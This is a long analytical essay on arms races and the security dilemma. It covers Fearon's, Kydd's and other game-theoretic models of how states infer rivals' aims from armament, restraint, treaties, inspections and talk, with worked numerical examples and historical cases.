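Jervis argues in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that if arms control is meant to make war less likely, its theory has to rest on a theory of what causes war. In the spiral view, war comes from uncertainty about what a rival wants, and in the deterrence view it comes from uncertainty about what the rival can afford or will risk.

A government may well be unsure of both a rival's aims and its means. Suppose that a rival is greedy with probability 0.3 and, independently, has a robust economy with probability 0.5. With a robust economy, a greedy rival builds with probability 0.9 and a security seeker with probability 0.6, as in the first section's example. With a strained economy, these probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.2. An observer who sees a buildup then learns more about the rival's means than about its aims. The probability of a robust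 economy rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while q, the probability that the rival is greedy, rises only from 0.30 to 0.39, as before.

Restraint is weaker evidence of a state's aims when its ability to pay is in doubt. When ability to pay was not in doubt, a failure to build lowered q from 0.30 to 0.10. Now it lowers q only to 0.22, because many greedy states would have built if they could have afforded to. It also lowers the probability of a robust economy from 0.50 to 0.29. A dove could reasonably take the restraint as a sign of goodwill, while a hawk could reasonably take it as a sign of economic weakness and would see a reason to press harder.

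## When defensive and aggressive states arm alike

An observer learns nothing about a state's aims from a buildup that a greedy state and a security seeker would both have made. In Fearon's work on arms races, whether the two types arm alike depends on the price of weapons and how quickly rivals notice them. Offensive realists, who argue that great powers must compete for power because nothing else guarantees their survival, think the two types nearly always behave alike. Jervis and Glaser reply that the kind of weapon a state buys can reveal its motive even when the quantity does not.

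### Arming over many periods

In the model introduced earlier, from Fearon's 2011 draft, each of two states can add a unit of arms per period and then attack. Each state receives an income of v per period, and a unit of arms costs c. Arms last from one period to the next, and a war eliminates the loser. The winner keeps its own income and gains βv per period from the conquered state. A security seeker has a β of zero, and a higher β means a greedier state or a cheaper war. Each state weights next period's income by δ relative to this period's.

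In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times the defender's arms. Two greedy states that start with no arms both stop at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(m − 1). Each stops at 3 units when m is 1.5, as in the earlier example, at 1 unit when m is 3, and at 11 units when m is 1.1.

In a fuller version of the model, an advantage in arms raises the chance of victory without guaranteeing it. The level at which two states stop building then rises with their greed, the advantage of attack over defense, and how long a state can build unnoticed. It falls as war becomes more costly. Suppose c is half of v, δ is 0.9, and a state's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms. Two states with a β of 0.8 stop at 3 units each, and two with a β of 0.5 stop at 1. But if a lead counts for more in battle, so that the odds of victory equal the cube of the ratio between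 the arsenals, the less greedy pair also stops at 3. An observer would therefore have to know how decisive a lead in arms is before inferring greed from 3 units.

### When security seekers build too

The states in those examples know each other's types. Fearon also considers a case with private motives. Each state starts with 1 unit and thinks its rival is greedy with probability q, and even two greedy states would be at peace with 2 units each. His Proposition 7 states that greedy states always build, and that security seekers build if

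q > c(1 − δ) / (δ · v · p(2,1)),

where p(2,1) is the chance that a state with 2 units defeats a state with 1.

The numerator is the price of a unit spread evenly over all future periods. A security seeker that does not buy the unit saves this money but faces a probability q that its rival is greedy. A greedy rival builds, attacks at once and wins with probability p(2,1). The loser forfeits its income from the next period onwards, so the denominator includes δ and v. With c = 0.5, δ = 0.85, v = 1 and p(2,1) = 2/3, the threshold for q is 0.075/0.567, or about 0.13.

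If q, the probability that a rival is greedy, is 0.1, security seekers do not build, so seeing a buildup raises q to 1. Two security seekers (81% of pairs) stay at 1 unit each. Two greedy states (1% of pairs) both build and remain at peace. In the other 18%, a greedy state builds while the security seeker does not, then attacks with a two-thirds chance of winning. The security seeker learns from the buildup that its rival is greedy, but too late to respond.

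If q is 0.5, everyone builds, and q is still 0.5 afterwards. Unlike in Kydd's spiral game, all security seekers here share one estimate of q and act alike, so their arms race wastes money without making anyone more suspicious.

The draft gives no proof of Proposition 7, which does not quite hold for these values. A greedy state that expects every rival to match it cannot win anything by building. It gains only protection from other greedy states, and if β is 0.8, that protection justifies building only when q is above about 0.22. When q is between 0.13 and 0.22, neither type can follow a fixed rule. Greedy states would exploit security seekers if none of them built, but if all of them built, greedy states would stop building and security seekers would no longer need to build.

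Both types must then build some of the time. For example, when q, the observer's probability that the state is greedy, is 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which security seekers build with probability 0.91 and greedy states with probability 0.58. A buildup lowers q to 0.14 and a failure to build raises it to 0.55, so an observer who treated arming as a sign of greed would revise its belief in the wrong direction.

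Reputation also changes the inference. Fearon considers a state that is probably greedy facing one that is probably a security seeker. The suspected state has little to fear from such a rival, so it builds only if it is greedy, and even then not always. The trusted state builds if it is greedy and sometimes if it is not, because it has good reason to fear its rival. Building therefore proves that the suspected state is greedy but is only weak evidence that the trusted state is. If both build, each rightly becomes more suspicious of the other, but they remain at peace because 2 units each is enough to deter even a greedy state.

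### Cheap arms and quick detection

Cheaper weapons make a buildup less informative, because a security seeker will pay a small price to insure against a small risk. If greedy states still stop at 2 units each, halving the price halves the threshold for q to about 0.07. If weapons were free, every security seeker would build, however much it trusted its rival. Fearon points out that informal accounts of the security dilemma tend to ignore the cost of arms, although in his model the dilemma exists only if arms cost something.

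Better monitoring has a similar effect. A period in the model is the time a state can build before its rival notices and responds. Better monitoring shortens this time, which reduces both a rival's head start and the cost of insuring against it. If the period in the example is halved, each state can add half a unit for half the price before the other reacts. Security seekers then start to build when q passes 0.07 instead of 0.13, and everyone builds once it passes 0.15 instead of 0.22.

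Governments usually want inspections so they can trust each other more. In this example, inspections also lower the level at which greedy states stop arming, from 2 units each to 1.5. The states end up with fewer weapons but learn less about each other from the weapons they buy.

### The peaceful state with the larger arsenal

Fearon finds that when a known greedy state faces a known security seeker and both start with no arms, the security seeker arms more heavily. This contradicts the common assumption that the more heavily armed of two rivals is the more ambitious. The security seeker needs arms to deter an attack, whereas the greedy state has no attack to deter and wants arms only if it can use them to win.

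If the security seeker were certain to build, the greedy state would not build, and the security seeker could then save its money. But if the security seeker did not build, the greedy state would build and attack. So in equilibrium each state builds with some probability rather than with certainty. Fearon takes these probabilities to reflect small differences between leaders that the other side cannot see.

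The table gives his results for three sets of values, with c at 0.5 and v at 1.

| Outcome | β = 0.8, δ = 0.85 | β = 0.8, δ = 0.8 | β = 0.7, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, security seeker has 1 unit and greedy state has none | 98.6% | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| Peace, security seeker has 2 units and greedy state has 1 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Peace, both have 2 units | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.07% |
| War | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

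Whenever peace lasts, the security seeker has at least as many weapons as the greedy state, and almost always more. With the first set of values, the security seeker builds in the opening period with probability 0.89, and the greedy state with probability 0.01. Suppose a third country knows that one of the two is greedy but not which. If it sees only one of them build, the chance that the builder is greedy is about 0.2%.

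In the last two columns, reducing β from 0.8 to 0.7 surprisingly makes war more likely, because the security seeker relaxes and is more often caught unprepared. Once both states have built a unit, the chance that the race will end in war rises from 9% to 46%. War becomes impossible only when the greedy state values conquest too little to arm for it.

These results come from an extreme case in which the security seeker wants nothing and the greedy state's only enemy would never attack it. A greedy state with several hostile neighbors would also need arms for protection, and Fearon adds that some governments may build large forces for domestic reasons that also make them expansionist. When he gives both states the same greed but lets one build faster, the faster builder usually ends up better armed, so the size of its arsenal reflects its industrial capacity. The model therefore shows that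 an observer cannot rank two rivals by greed simply by counting their weapons, but it does not show that large arsenals belong to peaceful states.

Arms can also make a rival more dangerous without any change in what it wants. In a later model, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) finds that the expense of deterrence makes peace less attractive to the state that pays for it. Its rival then has to arm more heavily to deter it, which makes peace less attractive to the rival too. As this continued, a government could be right to feel more threatened but wrong to raise q.

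### The case that intentions are unknowable

Mearsheimer (2006), in the two-part interview *Conversations in International Relations*, bases offensive realism on five assumptions. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every great power has some ability to attack, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, that states want to survive, and that great powers calculate rationally how to do so. He concludes that each great power must fear the others, cannot call on anyone for help, and is safest when it is much stronger than everyone else. A security seeker will therefore look for chances to gain power just as a greedy state does, and an observer will see the same buildup from both.

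The argument depends most on the third assumption. In the second part of the interview, Mearsheimer says that states that wanted only to survive, and knew this about each other, would have nothing to fear. He accepts that his theory would suffer a "mortal blow" if someone showed that states can communicate their intentions. He has not softened his conclusion since. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) calls competition among great powers endemic.

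Sebastian Rosato defends the third assumption more fully in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief from International Security. He first argues that even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them.

He also thinks outsiders cannot infer those plans from a country's character. Historians still dispute what imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted, and even knowing what a country wants would not reveal its plans, because a security seeker may plan to make itself safe by destroying its rivals. A low q therefore does not guarantee safety, as Kydd's frightened security seekers show.

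Rosato argues that states also cannot reliably infer a great power's intentions from its behavior. Great powers seldom make deep cuts in their arms, because cuts would expose them to attack and might suggest weak resolve. They have too many missions to buy only defensive weapons. The institutions they join cannot punish them, and their past actions were taken by different leaders in different circumstances. Whether peaceful or not, they have reasons to mislead, and their intentions may change. In a later book, Rosato argues that mistrust persisted even in supposedly friendly cases, such as Germany and Russia under Bismarck and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War.

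Much of this is persuasive as an argument against certainty, but a state does not need certainty to hold back. In the example of Proposition 7, a security seeker that puts q at 0.05 is uncertain about its rival and still does better by not building. Mearsheimer's conclusion requires q to be high enough, or arms cheap enough, that security seekers prefer to build, but his assumptions do not establish either condition. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, replied to Rosato's longer article on the subject. Kydd's general answer to offensive realism is that a state can reveal itself as a security seeker through costly restraint.

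The argument about future intentions is stronger. Suppose, in the same example, that a peaceful rival has a small probability of turning greedy in each period and that weapons last forever. A security seeker can then pay once for protection in every later period. It should build if the probability is above about 0.02 per period, a much lower threshold than 0.13. The threshold would be higher if weapons were expensive to maintain or soon became obsolete. Even so, a government that trusts its rival's present leaders may build because it is unsure about their successors, and outsiders could easily mistake this caution for greed.

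### Offensive and defensive weapons

Jervis argues that how much a state's arms reveal about its aims depends on two features of military technology. The first is whether offense has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The second is whether offense and defense are distinguishable, meaning that the weapons that protect a state do not also enable it to attack. Combining the two gives four situations.

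| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons not distinguishable** | Security seekers buy the same arms as aggressors and may strike first | The kind of weapon reveals nothing, but very high spending is some evidence of greed |
| **Weapons distinguishable** | Security seekers can buy defensive arms, unless these cost too much | Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive arms, so buying them reveals greed |

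Jervis thinks most of history resembles the top right cell and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. In the top right cell, a state's military spending reveals its aims only when compared with what it needs for defense. In January 1939, Mussolini told British prime minister Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could successfully attack Germany any longer, and asked why Germany wanted more weapons. Chamberlain was right to be suspicious, but Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

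Greedy states and security seekers can arm differently in the bottom row, where offensive weapons are distinguishable from defensive ones. Suppose the probability q that a state is greedy is initially 0.3, and that greedy states buy offensive weapons with probability 0.8 and security seekers with probability 0.2. A purchase then raises q to 0.63. If offense has such an advantage that security seekers buy the weapons with probability 0.7, a purchase raises q only to 0.33. For a purchase to be strong evidence of greed, the weapons must be distinguishable and security seekers must be able to manage without the offensive ones.

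A state's weapons do not always show whether its aims are defensive or aggressive. Jervis notes that a state seeking only security may need offensive weapons to recover lost territory, force an enemy to make peace or help an ally. After the First World War, France could protect its allies in Eastern Europe only by being able to attack Germany. Aggressive states also buy defenses. Hitler fortified Germany's western border, and in 1936 his foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their policies once they saw that France could no longer enter Germany. In 1973, Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles to cover its attack on Israel.

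Mearsheimer argues that people cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, though he concedes that if they could, a state could signal peaceful aims by building only defensive ones. Rosato cites the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, where governments failed to agree on a distinction. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at".

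At the interwar talks, however, Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, argued that the lack of a precise boundary between offensive and defensive weapons did not prevent sensible people from recognizing clear cases on either side. Jervis reports that most governments agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker because they could break through fortifications. Fixed guns and forts cannot occupy territory, so a state that relied mainly on them could not threaten its neighbors much, even if it wanted to.

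The same weapon can serve different purposes depending on how an army uses it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, points out that Germany's tanks favored attack because they formed independent divisions that could move ahead of the infantry. Tanks spread among infantry divisions could move only at walking pace. An observer who only counted tanks would miss this difference, but one who watched training and organization might notice it.

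Scholars also disagree about how to define the balance between offense and defense. Bressler and colleagues list several definitions, including Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann's, which compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. Some writers count only technology, while others include geography and doctrine. Governments have often misjudged the balance, usually by overestimating how easily attacks would succeed. A security seeker that makes this mistake will buy offensive weapons, so an observer has to know what the rival believes about war to interpret the purchase.

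### Missile defense

Jervis argues that between nuclear powers, even an interceptor that can only shoot down incoming missiles can be an offensive weapon. Each side's safety rests on its ability to retaliate against the other's cities. A state that could shield its own cities would no longer have to fear retaliation and could use its missiles to demand changes.

Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 15. If its rival fired all 100 first, 85 would get through. But if the state with the shield struck first and destroyed 90 of its rival's missiles, the shield could stop the remaining 10. The shield is therefore much more useful to a state that strikes first than to one that waits to be attacked.

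Even so, the rival should not simply conclude that the builder is greedy. Jervis observes that people strongly want something more to protect them than the other side's fear of retaliation, and that a state with no plans to expand will find it hard to believe that its shield frightens anyone. If greedy states were only 1.5 times as likely as security seekers to build a shield, building one would be weak evidence of greed, no matter how seriously it threatened the rival's deterrent.

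Offense and defense can still be distinguished in this case by what a weapon protects, rather than by the weapon itself. Some supporters of arms control opposed defending cities but favored defending missile fields, because protecting its missiles lets a state retaliate after an attack but does not make it safe for that state to strike first. Missiles on submarines offered a similar distinction. They were hard to find and, when Jervis was writing in 1978, probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, so a state could buy more of them without threatening its rival's missiles. A state that wanted to strike first would also need the means to hunt its rival's submarines, which a state seeking security could choose not to develop. But navies also hunted submarines to protect merchant shipping, so this evidence was ambiguous for a country that depended on the sea.

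## Whether restraint and arms control can reveal a defensive state

A state whose weapons could be used for attack or defense may try to show its aims by giving some of them up. Offensive realists such as Rosato doubt that this can work. In their view, a cut large enough to convince a rival would leave the state exposed, while a greedy state could safely make a smaller one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that security seekers can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual restraint than greedy states will. His 2005 book goes further, claiming that they can always find a suitable first step.

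### Kydd's reassurance game

In each of two rounds, two states decide simultaneously whether to arm or hold back, and each sees what the other did in the first round before the second begins. The first round is a trial whose payoffs are s times those of the second, so s, for stakes, measures how much the trial matters relative to the main exchange. Each state's trust, t, is the probability 1 − q that its rival is a security seeker.

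Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, took the game into a laboratory with the following second-round payoffs.

| | Both hold back | Only this state arms | Both arm | Only the rival arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Greedy state | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The greedy state has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, so it arms in the final round whatever it expects its rival to do. The security seeker has Stag Hunt preferences and holds back in that round only if it sees at least an even chance that its rival will too. If t is below 1/2 and the two sides learn nothing from the trial, even two security seekers will arm.

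Now suppose everyone expects security seekers to hold back in the trial and greedy states to arm. Each state's choice in the trial then reveals its type. Two security seekers will hold back again in the second round. In any other pair, both states will arm.

For this to be an equilibrium, a greedy state must not want to imitate a security seeker. Holding back in the trial costs it s/3 whatever its rival does, since it gets 2/3 instead of 1 against a rival that holds back and 0 instead of 1/3 against one that arms. In return, a rival that is a security seeker will hold back in the second round, and the greedy state can exploit it for 1 instead of 1/3. This gain of 2/3 comes with probability t. The greedy state therefore refuses to imitate if s/3 ≥ 2t/3, or

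s ≥ 2t.

A security seeker must also be willing to take the risk. By holding back in the trial it gains s/3 if its rival does the same and loses s/3 if its rival arms. It also gets 2/3 more in the second round if the rival is a security seeker. It holds back if ts/3 + 2t/3 ≥ (1 − t)s/3, which simplifies to s(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t. This always holds when t is 1/2 or more. When t is lower, the condition is

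s ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

| Trust (t) | Lowest stakes at which greedy states refuse to imitate | Highest stakes that security seekers accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | No limit |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

The upper limit equals the lower one divided by 1 − 2t, so the range is never empty. This is why Kydd claims, in a passage Yoder and Haynes quote, that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

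But the range of first cuts that separate the types becomes very narrow as trust falls. Suppose the main exchange concerns 1,000 missiles and the stakes are proportional to the number of missiles. At a trust of 1/3, any first cut of at least 667 missiles will work. At 0.1 the cut has to be between 200 and 250 missiles, and at 0.05 between 100 and 111. A government that slightly misjudged the military value of its own missiles would choose a cut outside the range.

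Unequal trust complicates the choice further, although Kydd shows that it does not change his main results. The state that trusts its rival more must take the larger step. With a trust of 0.2 it must risk 0.40 to 0.67, while a rival with a trust of 0.1 need risk only 0.20 to 0.25. This is because a greedy state expects to gain more from deceiving a rival it considers more likely to be harmless, so only a larger sacrifice can rule out deception.

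### When the first step is the wrong size

If the stakes are too high, security seekers arm in the trial along with greedy states, so the trial reveals nothing about either state's type. If the stakes are too low, greedy states sometimes hold back too. For example, at a trust of 1/3 and stakes of 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which greedy states hold back in the trial with probability 1/4. Restraint then raises trust from 1/3 to only 2/3, instead of to 1. Even after both states have shown restraint, a security seeker holds back in the second round with a probability of only 3/4.

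When trust is already high and the stakes are low, greedy and defensive states both hold back in the trial. A greedy state holds back because its rival will lower its guard anyway, and the greedy state can wait for the larger prize. An observer should therefore learn nothing about a trusted state's aims from its small acts of restraint.

The game also has an equilibrium, at any level of trust and any stakes, in which every state arms in both rounds. A state that expects its rival to arm regardless gains nothing by holding back and loses s/3. Kydd sets this outcome aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, because two fairly trusting security seekers would be unlikely to settle on an arms race when they could both do better. That is reasonable when t is 0.6 but less convincing when t is 0.1, because two deeply suspicious governments could easily expect the worst of each other and have no chance to find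 out they were wrong.

### Whether trust can be too low

Roseanne McManus, a political scientist at Penn State, and her coauthors are less hopeful about arms cuts. They argue in a 2026 article, summarized in Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, that domestic policies are often more useful for building trust between rivals. They begin with a two-round game much like Kydd's and find that when trust is below a minimum level, the states cannot build more of it. A very suspicious state arms in the first round. Its rival foresees this and arms as well, even if it is a security seeker and trusts the other side.

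Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the first step. McManus and her coauthors start with two rounds that matter equally, which fixes the stakes, s, at 1. With the payoffs in the first table, security seekers accept those stakes only if their trust, t, is at least 1/4. A state with a trust of 0.1 would need a first round between a fifth and a quarter as large as the second, which is impossible when the rounds are equal.

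Even when states can choose the stakes freely, they may still need a minimum level of trust to separate the types. With the payoffs used so far, a successful trial is worth the same to both types, since each gains 2/3 in the second round. If exploiting a rival is instead worth 4/3 to a greedy state, that state gives up more by holding back in the trial but also stands to gain more later. It then refuses to imitate a security seeker only if the first step, s, is at least 3t/(1 + t). At a trust of 0.1 this is about 0.27, but security seekers accept no more than 0.25. No first step separates the types until t reaches 1/8.

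In the payoffs that McManus and her coauthors use in their illustrations, a greedy state also values exploitation 1.5 times as much as a security seeker values mutual restraint. With equal stakes in every round, those payoffs give a minimum trust of 0.30. The best possible choice of stakes lowers it to about 0.17, so fixed stakes account for only part of the barrier.

Yoder and Haynes defend Kydd's general claim by pointing out that being exploited hurts both types equally, while only a greedy state gives up anything by not exploiting others, so security seekers must always be more willing to cooperate. This argument works for a single round. In a two-round game, however, a greedy state can also use restraint to set up a later betrayal, and if the betrayal is valuable enough, it will give up more for that opportunity than a security seeker will give up for peace. The condition in Kydd's 2000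 article therefore matters, because whether reassurance is possible between very distrustful states depends on how much the greedy type wants what it could take.

### Domestic policy as a first step

McManus and her coauthors propose that a state too distrustful to cut its arms should look for a signal that its rival cannot exploit. They call a choice independent to the extent that its payoff does not depend on what the other state does. The payoff from an arms cut depends heavily on whether the rival also cuts. Land reform or a new welfare system has much the same payoff for the government whatever foreigners do. Press freedom is in between, because a hostile power might use a free press to meddle.

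Independence can be added to the first table's payoffs by fixing a share of each state's first-round payoff at what it would have received from a harmless rival, however the rival behaves. At a trust of 0.1, a share of one quarter raises the highest stakes a security seeker will accept from 0.25 to 0.57. A share of one half or more removes the upper limit, because a security seeker then does at least as well by following its own preferences even if it is certain that its rival will arm. Greedy states still refuse to imitate when s is 0.20 or more. A government can then begin with a large reform instead of searching for a gesture of exactly the right size. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, freed dissidents and loosened censorship before he signed a missile treaty in 1987.

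A domestic policy is evidence about foreign policy only if the two are correlated, and the correlation is often weak. Suppose that security seekers would adopt a certain reform with probability 0.8 and greedy states with probability 0.4. At an initial trust of 0.1, the reform raises trust to 0.08/0.44, or about 0.18. This is still low, but it widens the range for a first arms cut from 0.20–0.25 to 0.36–0.57. McManus and her coauthors therefore see domestic reform as a way to start a process that arms control can continue.

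Their second historical case is less relevant to the question of aggressive aims. After Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in 1961, his government suppressed Communists and pushed through economic reforms while the United States withheld recognition and aid. This reassured American officials, who then began to cooperate. They had wanted to know whether Park would side with them or with the Communist states, and a government can make that clear without showing whether it wants to conquer anyone.

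### Rising powers and unclear signals

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that many models of reassurance leave out other conditions that can make restraint harder to interpret, such as a shift in power. A rising state may behave well because its neighbors are still strong enough to punish it, so its good behavior reveals little about what it will do once they no longer are.

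In Kydd's game, a rise in power can increase what a greedy state would gain by waiting. If the greedy state's second-round gain from a successful deception doubles from 2/3 to 4/3, it refuses to imitate a security seeker only when s is at least 4t. The limit for security seekers does not change, and the two limits cross when t is 1/4. Below that level of trust, a rising state cannot prove its good faith with any first step. By contrast, Yoder observes that a rising state's claim that it is willing to fight becomes more credible, because it will be more willing to fight as it grows stronger.

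An observer may also not know which issue a signal concerns. A land power that scraps its battle fleet may have no wish to expand at all, or only no wish to expand overseas. Yoder gives the example of China, whose disputes with the United States over Taiwan are weak evidence of whether it will uphold the rules of the world economy. A state with hostile aims has reason to attribute its unfriendly acts to issues its rival cares little about, and to present its friendly acts as evidence of its aims on the issues its rival cares about most.

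Yoder concludes that reassurance is harder than showing resolve, not that it is impossible. A state that wants to prove it will fight can often find a signal that does it no harm if it is telling the truth. A security seeker usually has to accept some real danger to show its aims are defensive. Because it is reluctant to do so, an imitator's modest gestures look more normal.

### Treaties as a screen

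A state can propose a treaty and see whether its rival accepts, instead of waiting for the rival to volunteer restraint. This distinguishes defensive rivals from greedy ones only if a greedy state would lose too much by signing.

Suppose a treaty bans a type of weapon and saves each signatory 2 in military spending. A security seeker values the weapon at 1, for protection, and a greedy state values it at 5, for what it could seize. If both had to obey the treaty, a security seeker would gain 1 by signing and a greedy state would lose 3. Only security seekers would sign, so an observer could lower q to zero for any state that signed. But if the treaty banned an obsolete weapon worth 0.5 to each type, both would sign to save the money and q would not change.

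States can also sign arms control treaties for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons to negotiate (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. The Nixon administration pursued all three when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A greedy state will sign a treaty that limits only the weapons in which its rival is ahead, so an observer needs to ask what the signatory has given up.

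In a 2001 article on the enlargement of NATO, Kydd applied similar reasoning to the conditions for joining an alliance. NATO asked candidates from Central and Eastern Europe to settle border and ethnic disputes peacefully and to put their armed forces under civilian control. These terms would be hard to accept for a government that hoped to reopen a quarrel with its neighbors but easy for one with no such plans. But if the benefits of membership are too great, a greedy government will meet the conditions to obtain them. Kydd also argued that enlargement could damage trust with Russia while building trust among NATO's members.

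The weapons ban example assumed that signatories obey. Suppose instead that a greedy state can sign, secretly keep its weapons and gain 3 from its rival's false sense of security. It loses 6 if it is caught, which happens with probability d. Its expected gain from signing and cheating is 3(1 − d) − 6d, or 3 − 9d, so it refuses to sign only if the chance of detection is at least one in three. With weaker inspection, both greedy and defensive states sign, as Britain's 1935 naval agreement with Hitler illustrates.

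Detection helps only if someone acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that the U.S. government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements its opponents have abandoned. If a state in the example escaped punishment half the times it was caught, the chance of detection would have to rise from one third to two thirds.

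The institute also doubts that hostile states are willing to limit the weapons their political goals depend on. If they do refuse, a treaty covering those weapons is a good test of their aims, and a state gives up little by proposing one. The danger that hostile states will sign and then cheat is a stronger hawkish argument against such treaties.

### Inspection and the risk of attack

Coe and Vaynman argue that better inspection, which could help solve this problem, can also expose a state to attack. In their model, one state may arm in secret and a second may monitor it. If the second state's spies and satellites would catch cheating soon enough, the two can agree on limits without inspections. Otherwise, the first state has to let inspectors in. If inspections revealed only violations, some agreement would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat.

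In the treaty example, the danger of exposure can prevent inspections from separating greedy states from security seekers. Suppose that inspections detect a violation with probability d, but also reduce any signatory's payoff by 2d because they expose its defenses. A greedy state then stays out if d is at least about 27%, and a security seeker signs if d is no more than 50%, so any d between these levels separates the two. If exposure does three times as much harm, a greedy state stays out only when d is at least 20%, but a security seeker signs only when d is at most about 17%, so no level of inspection attracts the security seeker while keeping the greedy state out.

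A state with defensive aims might resist inspections to hide its weakness, as Britain did between the world wars. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. An observer who took Britain's resistance as evidence of a secret buildup would have been wrong.

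American officials made a similar mistake about Iraq. The security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors investigating the concealment would also learn about his protection. Some intelligence analysts suggested that fear for the regime might explain Iraq's behavior, but senior officials took its refusals as a sign that it still had weapons to hide. If greedy states refuse intrusive inspection with probability 0.9 and security seekers in Iraq's position refuse with probability 0.7, a refusal should raise q only from 0.30 to about 0.36.

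Technology can ease the conflict between inspection and security. Talks in 1964 on freezing American and Soviet missile forces failed, but the similar strategic arms talks that followed succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles was harder to reach because satellites could lose track of their mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either.

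The later round produced a narrower arrangement, which gave inspectors access to one missile factory. A sensor there could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had by then also decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. They accepted partly because inspections had become less risky, so a government that treated their acceptance entirely as evidence of changed aims would have lowered q too far.

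The timing of an agreement can have other explanations. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries (New Books Network, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*).

A treaty that works well may reveal very little about its signatories, since enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman's model also lets the monitoring state offer better terms on the issues in dispute in return for compliance. In the example of the weapons ban, a concession worth more than 3 would make even a greedy state willing to sign and obey. The rival would then be safe from the banned weapon, but q would not change because both types would accept.

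### What talk can add

Game theorists call promises without inspection or enforcement "cheap talk", meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. Such messages seem useless between rivals who each want the other to disarm, an objection the game theorist Robert Aumann raised in 1990.

Baliga and Sjöström find that talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero when very few states are committed to arming and the others arm only as a precaution. Talk prevents the race in this case because the most dangerous states are rare. It does not expose those states, since they send the same conciliatory message as the most peaceful ones.

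The result also requires the advantage of striking or arming first to be small. If it is large, even a state that expects restraint will want to move first, and messages will not dissuade it. One side's sincerity does not guarantee success either. Baliga and Sjöström describe Britain's approach to Germany in 1912 as a sincere attempt to avoid a naval race, and say Britain meant to build only if Germany did not seem conciliatory. Winston Churchill proposed a pause in construction for 1913, but the Germans took a hard line and the race went ahead.

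In Acharya and Ramsay's more pessimistic model of the security dilemma, discussed earlier, states can only send messages that require them to give nothing up. Yoder and Haynes therefore deny that it refutes Kydd's model, in which states show that their aims are defensive by taking risks. But talk could still help in Kydd's game, because an arms cut works as a test only if both sides understand it as one. If a government says in advance which missiles it will scrap and what it expects in return, its rival is less likely to overlook the cut or mistake it for routine maintenance. A greedy state could make the same announcement, but it would then have to carry out the cut or reveal its aims by failing to do so.

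Sending a message can also harm the sender, as when a public offer to an enemy does political damage. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups that meet repeatedly over generations. After an alarming encounter, a normal group sometimes sends such a message to reassure the other. Bad groups sometimes imitate it, but the messages still make conflict less likely to begin, provided that the harm to the sender is neither too small nor too large. However, if there is even a small chance that a failed attempt at reconciliation becomes public, conflicts that do begin last longer, because later generations can see the record of failure, which a private offer would keep from them.

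## How people and governments have read buildups

In Kydd's models, anyone who sees a rival arm or hold back revises q correctly. Researchers have looked for evidence that people do this in laboratory games, opinion surveys, government archives and records of past crises. The theory should predict behavior best in the laboratory, where an experimenter can set the payoffs and tell each player exactly how likely a rival is to be greedy.

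### Kydd's reassurance game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University. Each session repeated Kydd's two-round game between 24 and 43 times, for a total of 8,046 observations. A computer paired the players at random and made each a security seeker or a greedy type. Players chose to cooperate, which stood for holding back, or to defect, which stood for arming. The payoffs were those given in the previous section, paid in dollars.

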